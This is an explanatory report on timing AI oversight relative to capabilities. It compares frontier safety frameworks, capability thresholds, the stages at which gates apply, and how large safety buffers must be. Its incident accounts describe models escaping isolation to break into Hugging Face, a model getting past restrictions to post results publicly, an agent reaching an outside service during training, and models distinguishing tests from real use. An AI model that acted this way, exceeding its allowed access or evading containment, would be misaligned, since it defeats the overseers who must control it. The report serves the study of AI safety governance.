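# Building oversight before the AI capabilities it must oversee

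## What it means to build oversight first

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have promised that monitoring, security and other safeguards will be working before a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. The promise is about order. A developer can build the means of watching and restraining a model before the model has a dangerous ability, while the ability is emerging, or after something has gone wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote about the risks of developing and testing models inside the company. Its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks", it wrote, in a statement that Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.)

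A month earlier, OpenAI had published an unusually full account of a case in which oversight partly lagged behind capability. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff were given limited, monitored use of the model, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small number of the earlier situations with the new safeguards running. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

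Only some of the safeguards were ready on time. General monitoring and the power to withdraw access were in place when staff began to use the model, and without them OpenAI would probably have found the problem later. OpenAI also had tests, but had designed them for models that work in shorter stretches. The monitor for whole sessions did not exist until after the behaviour it was meant to catch had occurred. If OpenAI had gone straight from testing to public release, far more people would have been using the model while this gap existed.

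### What counts as oversight, and when it is ready

Oversight infrastructure is the equipment and staff a developer uses to watch and restrain its models. It includes logs of what a model did, monitors that check those logs for signs of trouble, people who review alerts, the power to stop a model, and limits on the files, tools and networks it can reach. "Safeguard" is a broader term for any measure that lowers the risk from a model, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from theft.

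Some of these parts can work much better than others. In September 2026 an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reached an outside service during a training exercise at OpenAI, although the company meant to keep training cut off from the internet. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. In November the company described a central system for stopping research work, OpenAI's *Control Room*, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time people take to reach the decision.

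A company that reports a safeguard as "in place" may mean any of four things:

- **Planned.** The company has decided to have the safeguard and may have published a description or a date. Nothing yet restrains a model.
- **Built.** The software exists, or the reviewers have their jobs, but the safeguard may be running nowhere, or only in a trial.
- **Switched on.** The safeguard operates on the model in question at the stage in question. A monitor that covers staff use does nothing about a training run that it does not examine.
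- **Shown to work.** Someone has tried the safeguard against the behaviour that it should catch and has counted the misses.

The last two can come in either order. OpenAI tested its session monitor on replays before it gave staff access again, which is the better order. It is harder to say how much the replays prove, because the set was small, a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour (as OpenAI points out), and the company graded the severity of the misses itself. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but that finding depends partly on the monitor under test. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists stronger kinds of evidence: trials on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system.

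### Why release is too late a gate

A gate is a point that a model may not pass until some condition is met. For most products, the natural gate is the sale. Car makers can wait until just before then to run crash tests because a car in the factory endangers hardly anyone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that this comparison fails for powerful AI, because a developer can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it in-house. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy. Employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, during training or while staff are using it. A test just before release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. METR instead compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which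 society requires strong security long before anyone uses them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the period before a model's release into stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞. A classifier here is a program that checks requests or actions and blocks dangerous ones.

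| Stage | What the model does | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Undergoes training and testing, and runs experiments, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Does real work for staff, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Serves individuals and organisations at large | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

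According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the tightest control over the research stage. Models at this stage have not yet had the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers also sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would. For example, the company set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, the Navier–Stokes problem. And in training, models carry out huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. OpenAI sees another major change in risk when a model moves to internal deployment, because its actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

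The plainest evidence against relying on checks at release is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the break-in, so a condition on release would never have applied to it. Testing also added to the danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full ability in cybersecurity.

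Oversight practice had long centred on public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment as the decision that risk evaluation informs, but notes that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that policymakers and the public still cannot see how companies use their systems internally, so they can do little to make up for the missing governance.

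Some gates have since moved earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on severe risks, already required safeguards during development for models at its highest level of danger, whether or not it planned to release them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it according to a score. The release gate is still useful. METR itself calls testing before release likely necessary, because release is when outsiders first get the chance to misuse a model.

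### The case for building first

The argument needs three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Safeguards take time to build. Suppose a monitor takes ten weeks to build and test, and the developer learns only four weeks ahead that a dangerous ability is coming. The model then runs for six weeks without the monitor, unless the developer stops work. The exposed period is the building time minus the warning time, and a developer can shorten it by building faster, getting earlier warning, pausing, or starting before there is any warning. OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that building times run to weeks or months. After the July break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It published its description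 of Control Room in November, though publication dates are only a rough guide to when a system began working.

Some harms cannot be undone, as the long-running model of July 2026 showed in a small and fairly harmless way. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the model got past its restrictions and posted them to a public code repository. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the same public benchmark had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model. A leak of a model's weights would be equally irreversible, with much higher stakes. METR adds that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by switching the model off, but once the weights exist, someone may steal them even if training has stopped.

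Pressure to proceed grows once a capability exists. A model that can do research is most valuable to the company that owns it, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes developers as relying more and more on capable internal models for engineering and AI research. Withdrawing such a model slows the company down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who was encouraged by the July pause because the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though that slowed its own work. Mowshowitz agreed that this was good news, but thought it was a bad sign that the decision was unusual enough to be news.

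This last premise has the weakest support. It is plausible, as anyone who has worked to a deadline will recognise, but the 2026 episodes include a company that did stop. The episodes cannot show how often a company felt the pressure and went ahead, because such decisions rarely become public.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others. It is strongest for irreversible harms and for protections that take a long time to build, such as security against theft. When a developer can easily detect and fix a failure, it may be sensible to wait and see what goes wrong.

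### The case against

A safeguard built for an ability that nobody has yet seen may target the wrong thing. Many controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden steps and asking the user's permission for sensitive ones. The July model misbehaved through sequences of steps, each of which could look acceptable alone. A developer that had spent the previous year perfecting action-by-action controls would still have been unprepared. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

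The main alternative to building everything in advance is iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps, learning from real use, and applying the lessons to the next model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, states this idea most fully. The company had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it thought safety meant treating existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant. For this reason it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It later came to see progress as continuous, a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, each system is good practice for the next, and deployment helps safety. The July episode fits the theory well, because limited use revealed what the tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

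Bengio and colleagues give another reason not to rely on tests alone. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until deployment. This finding fully supports neither side, because real use becomes more informative but is also where an unpleasant surprise is most likely.

The objections to iterative deployment mostly concern how much changes with each release. Robert Trager, an AI governance scholar, told Fortune (2025) that the method works best when a company deploys often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, said in the same article that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. Mowshowitz objects that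 if a company only patches each symptom of a failure as it appears, problems build up unnoticed, whereas finding the underlying cause makes the next model safer. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Delay also has drawbacks. Safeguards take money and computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing during development at 20 percent and predicted longer waits between releases. During those waits, people go without a model that would have helped them in medicine or science. OpenAI also argues that defenders now have a brief advantage in using AI to find and repair security weaknesses before attackers have similar tools, so a late release might leave systems less secure. OpenAI's commercial interest in that argument is no reason to dismiss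 it, but the argument is a much stronger case for giving defenders early access than for running a new model inside the company without a working monitor.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the use of weaker models

The difficulty of timing oversight predates modern AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called it the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects, and by the time they are apparent, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in the wrong measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

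David Collingridge was writing about whole technologies and their place in society. The dilemma he described is milder inside one company, because before release the developer still holds the only copies of the model and can withdraw it from staff at once, as OpenAI did. That is a reason to place gates early, while changing course is still fairly easy.

Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* summarizes Collingridge's remedy as keeping technology flexible and correctable and introducing it in small steps with feedback, rather than trying to predict better. Advocates of iterative deployment can claim this view as their own, but feedback and correction require safeguards. OpenAI learned from its July model because it had limited the model's use, monitored it and kept the power to stop it. A company without those safeguards would have learned much less from deploying iteratively. The two camps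 are therefore closer than they look. They disagree about which safeguards must be working at which gate, and how large a step a developer may take based on the results of the last one.

Developers can build much of the oversight equipment without knowing what the next model will do. They can set up logs, access limits, alert procedures and a stopping system around today's model, then measure how much activity the monitors miss, how often they raise false alarms and how long people take to respond. They can also use current models as attackers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research isolation so that the company can find weaknesses before a more capable model does.

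The judgement of what to look for transfers least well from weaker models to stronger ones. When earlier OpenAI models met a restriction, they generally stopped and went back to the user, whereas the July model often kept trying. A monitor for that persistence would have had little to catch in the earlier models, so developers would have learned almost nothing from a clean record on them. Developers can partly make up for this by instructing a weaker model to act out the misbehaviour, though it is uncertain how closely the act resembles the real thing. They can therefore build a safeguard and show that it works on a weaker model, but they have to repeat the trials on a stronger one, ideally before giving it anything important to do.

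## How company safety policies tie capabilities to safeguards

Most leading AI developers have included their promise to build oversight first in a published policy on severe risks, known as a frontier safety framework. The core of such a policy is a conditional, or if-then, commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before Z happens. The company must decide beforehand what it will do about a dangerous ability and notice the ability in time, but it does not have to predict when the ability will arise.

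Policies of this kind date from the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits METR with the general design. METR published its description of the design on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect, so Anthropic presumably knew of the proposal before the public did. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many more companies promised to publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had done so and that six, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

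Anthropic struggled to keep even procedural promises in the policy's first year. According to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), a review in October 2024 found that the company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold scaling margin mentioned in its policy. The company judged that none of this had created much risk, and it responded partly by extending the interval between tests to six months. Outsiders know of these small lapses only because Anthropic had written rules specific enough to make violations identifiable and then reported the violations.

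### The parts of a conditional commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, is useful to examine in detail because it describes nearly every step. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

The most fully developed rule in version 2.2 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the rule, is reached when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use these weapons. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

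To find out whether a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic first checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo full testing. A model qualified if there had been either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. It then went through a full assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Testers were to use versions without safety training, because a thief could remove it, and to allow for the tools and expertise of a realistic attacker.

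Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results. Under Anthropic's rule, an unclear result brought safeguards forward, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have postponed them.

A model at the threshold needed two sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. To limit misuse, the deployment standard required layered defences, testing by people trying to defeat them, monitoring, and quick repair of any weakness. The security standard required protection against theft of the model's weights by criminals, corporate spies and others, but not by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security to meet this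 second standard.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the security standard by excluding the risk from "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Previously Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. There may be good reasons for the change, since few companies can fully protect themselves against trusted staff. But it reduced the required protection without changing the threshold, so a reader who tracked only the thresholds would have missed it.

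This rule takes effect before release. Anthropic could neither deploy nor store a model above the threshold without the ASL-3 safeguards or an approved substitute, and it could not train further models of equal or greater ability without the security standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the requirements. If they decided to proceed, they first had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, but the policy gave neither body a veto at that point.

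Finally, the policy set out what Anthropic would do if a safeguard was missing. The same two officers could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on a single isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic thought the stronger steps "should rarely be necessary". Many frameworks are vague about this part, although it is the only part that has consequences for a company that is not ready.

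### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

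In cybersecurity, a model at OpenAI's High level removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. In biology and chemistry, the High level covers helping novices produce known threats, and the Critical level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

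OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, and can follow them with "deep dives" by experts. It treats each test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better techniques may later draw out more. A Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the results, judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions and the board may reverse them, whereas under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy the officers only had to inform the board before going ahead.

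OpenAI requires a model rated High to have suitable security during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model rated Critical must have sufficient safeguards during development too, because some of the dangers OpenAI lists at this level do not depend on a public release. These include an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and AI research so fast that oversight could no longer identify and reduce new risks. OpenAI also says the safeguards for Critical models must hold up against malicious insiders and outsiders, and against a misaligned model.

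The levels are less clearly separated in cybersecurity. Even at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model that can act alone for long periods and bypass its technical restraints, because it recognised that such a model could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. However, it is unclear whether a test or a training run counts as internal deployment, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. None of them was designated Critical, so this serious incident before release came from models below the level at which OpenAI had promised full safeguards throughout development. OpenAI has since designated a model as Critical for the first time, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that this model, Astra, was not involved in the break-in.

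### Which safeguard must exist before which event

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework when it assessed Astra. OpenAI had announced a revision in August 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. In a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026. The newest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that Stelling and colleagues examine is 3.0, and the table follows their account of it.

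| Framework | Trigger | Safeguard | Event that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Significant help with weapons for people with basic training | ASL-3 deployment and security standards, or interim measures of equal strength | Deployment and storage of the model; training of equally capable models waits for security only |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's job at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that the company has reduced misalignment risks to an acceptable level | As above for security; Anthropic develops the written case once a model has crossed |
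| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Substantial help for a state weapons programme | ASL-4 standards, not yet defined | Training or deployment, until Anthropic has at least described the safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High, biology and chemistry | Protection against misuse; security controls | External deployment for misuse; security applies during development |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High, cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model | As above, and large-scale internal deployment for misalignment |
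| OpenAI, version 2 | High, self-improvement | Security controls | Security applies during development |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical, any area | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Further development, though the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A "Critical Capability Level" | Recommended security level; possible measures against misuse | Deployment, on a "holistic" judgement of risk |

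Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to put into such a table, because many are worded as optional. The company matches each Critical Capability Level to a security level that draws on work by the research organisation RAND, and explains the match better than most companies do. For misuse, it describes measures that its response "may include". It also relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" makes the decisions, whereas version 2.0 of the rules named three councils.

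Some thresholds also became less precise between these versions. Version 2.0 described a model that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind learned that its earlier thresholds were wrong or wanted more leeway in applying them.

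Meta's framework instead starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Its strongest response applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to one of those outcomes. Meta clearly promises to stop development if its safeguards then prove inadequate. But whether a model meets the "uniquely enable" condition depends on what other tools exist. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model doesn't meet it, and the obligation to stop may never arise.

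xAI, which makes the Grok models, reserves a choice where others state a duty. It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An earlier draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds, and the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4 had come out the month before, and its results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

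### How the order can fail on paper

A company can follow its framework exactly and still have a dangerous model before it has the safeguards. In the main text of its framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But in the table of thresholds, it promises to "halt further development" only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so development could resume while those safeguards are still only planned.

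The two passages together are probably best read as barring development from resuming until the safeguards work, because the requirement in the main text has no exception. But a manager in a hurry could cite the table to restart development once the safeguards have been written down. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by changing "specified" to "implemented".

The trigger can also come too late. If a halt begins only after a model has crossed a threshold, the dangerous model already exists and could be stolen. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a less obvious form of this problem. The company would pause training if a new model matched one that already required the ASL-3 security standard, a rule that could not apply to the first such model. For that model, Anthropic relied on anticipating it, on interim measures, and on the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could choose to limit further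 training when a model was just below the threshold.

OpenAI's policy also requires safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. It promises to start, though not to finish, work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross any threshold. But not every model is tested early enough for the forecast to be reliable, because OpenAI runs its standard tests before deployment and assesses an earlier version only if its forecasts and threat models justify it. An inaccurate forecast could therefore lead OpenAI to skip the early tests that might correct it.

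A third weakness, tested in 2026, is that the policies leave safeguards for the highest capability levels undefined. Anthropic expected its highest weapons threshold to require ASL-4 standards and left their content to "a future update". OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. Anthropic's reason was that it could not foresee which measures would suit models far beyond the current frontier. Leaving a standard undefined is reasonable as long as the company defines it before it is needed.

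OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it released a Critical model, Astra, before finishing that update. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September.

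OpenAI still listed safeguards for Astra: stricter isolation, limits on network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. It suspended internal activities that fell short of the new security requirements, and it acted on the suspicion that Astra might be Critical rather than waiting for proof. These measures may have been as good as any that a revised framework would have contained. But OpenAI chose them when it already had the model and was considering a release, and outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against. A conditional commitment is supposed to set the required safeguards before a company is under that pressure.

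Several companies, including Anthropic in version 2.2, also allow themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones. This reasoning has some force, because strict controls on one model reduce the danger very little if anyone can use an equally dangerous model elsewhere. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the competitor. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but the least careful company with a comparable model still has some influence over everyone else's standards. The argument is much weaker for safeguards during development, because a competitor's careless release doesn't make an unmonitored model inside OpenAI safer.

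### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of these documents is a study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, which first appeared in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. The criteria come from an earlier paper that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

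Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and the criteria were weighted by importance. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the matter, 50 means it gives a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are published, so readers can dispute any score.

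The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Meta received 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon 18 and xAI 16. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. This is the most useful figure because it reflects only what at least one AI company has already put in writing, while the full scale measures a young industry against industries with decades of experience.

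Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on halting development when safeguards are inadequate, at 50 percent each. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. In the study, OpenAI lost points because its framework doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use, and Anthropic because its language is softer about deployment than about training. Oddly, xAI's "may temporarily" earned as much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's firmer promises, although the scoring was meant to penalise discretion. A reader who cares mainly about the promise to stop could reasonably rank xAI lower.

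Other choices also affect the ranking. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 percent. It scored Anthropic's version 2.2, so its figures do not describe the policy now in force. Rankings that consider more than the written framework can be very different. AI Lab Watch, the project that published *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gave Meta an overall grade of 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

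A more basic limit is that the study scores only what companies promise. A company may do more than it has published, or less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A high score also doesn't show that a threshold is set at the right level, since a company could define one precisely but set it too high to trigger any safeguards.

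Even so, the policies are weakest at specifying how well safeguards must work. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed, but none scored above 10 percent for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as the share of attempts to trick a model that may succeed. AI Lab Watch had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's framework, which it thought was clearer than the old one but did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The companies have mostly settled who will decide whether a safeguard is good enough, but those people are almost free to set the standard themselves.

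## How a developer can tell that a threshold is near

A conditional commitment does little good if the company discovers a dangerous ability on the day a model acquires it, because the safeguards will be late by however long they take to build. To serve as a warning, a capability test has to give a worrying result while the model is still below the threshold. The company also has to decide in advance how it will respond.

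### From a test score to a warning

Most capability tests measure something easier than the threshold itself. No company can ask a model to help make a real biological weapon, so testers use substitutes. The quickest are sets of questions that a model can answer in an afternoon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a much more demanding exercise in which novices simulate key steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

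A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that elicitation, the testers' attempt to draw the ability out, failed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a minimum for elicitation by requiring testers to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to explain the results and check the test design for faults. The policy left a margin for improvements after testing, since customers can fine-tune a model and a thief can use or modify it without restriction. Anthropic acknowledged that the size of these gains was very hard to estimate.

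The company also had no good way to measure how much elicitation techniques had improved since the last round of tests, so its policy called for retesting after six months even if effective compute had risen little. Each round of tests covered only the model as it was at the time, and staff added informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one clear alert level, a result that triggers preparations before the threshold is reached. The threshold was full automation of an entry-level researcher's job, and the alert level was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would treat a model below the alert level as safely below the threshold. Once a model reached the alert level, the company would start testing for the threshold itself, publish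 an update, and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The design is sensible because the easier test takes little effort to repeat and the preparations start early. Its weak point is the word "aim", because a company could reach the alert level with its security unfinished and still have kept its promise.

### How large the buffer must be

The safety buffer is how far below a threshold a developer must act for safeguards to be ready in time. Its size depends on how fast the AI's capabilities grow and how long the developer needs to prepare the safeguards.

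Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, and that testing, analysing the results and building the safeguards take *L* months in all. Work must then begin *L* months before the model reaches the threshold. Ability will double *L/d* times during those months, so at the start it stands at

threshold ÷ 2^(*L/d*)

and the buffer is a factor of 2^(*L/d*). If ability doubles every four months and the company needs ten, the buffer is 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

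These numbers can be applied to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If a company set a threshold at 40-hour tasks, it would have to start work when its models could complete tasks of about 7 hours. The table shows how the 7-hour figure changes under other assumptions, all of them illustrative.

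| Ability doubles every | Buffer if the company needs 10 months | Starting point for a 40-hour threshold | Buffer if the company needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours | 2 times |
| 4 months | 5.7 times | 7.1 hours | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 10.1 times | 4 hours | 4 times |
| 2 months | 32 times | 1.25 hours | 8 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the buffer. A company that finds progress is twice as fast as it assumed must therefore start preparing when ability reaches a thirty-second of the threshold instead of about a sixth, which may well mean it should have started already. The table also supports building safeguards in advance. When ability doubles every two months, cutting the preparation time from ten months to six shrinks the buffer from 32 to 8. A company whose safeguards already worked would need only enough buffer to cover testing.

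The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the company notices at once when a model reaches the starting point. If the company tests only every six months, a model may pass that point the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. In the worst case, this adds six months to the ten, and the buffer at a four-month doubling time rises from 5.7 to 16. If poor elicitation also brings out only half of the model's real ability, the required buffer doubles to 32. The sixfold scaling margin in Anthropic's early policy was a similar buffer, measured in effective compute rather than task length.

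Alert levels stated as ranges cause a similar difficulty. Anthropic's checkpoint, for example, covers tasks of two to eight hours. If the company's research threshold corresponded to 40-hour tasks, then with a four-month doubling time, a model that can do two-hour tasks would be about 17 months from the threshold, and one that can do eight-hour tasks about nine months. The company would have plenty of time if the model were at two hours, but slightly too little if it were at eight.

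The starting point must also be within the range that the tests can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which METR said was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. A threshold at 160 hours, with a 5.7-fold buffer, would require an alert at about 28 hours, where such tests could no longer distinguish one model from another. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Developers therefore have to spend some of their preparation time writing harder tests, which makes *L* longer.

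### When growth is not steady

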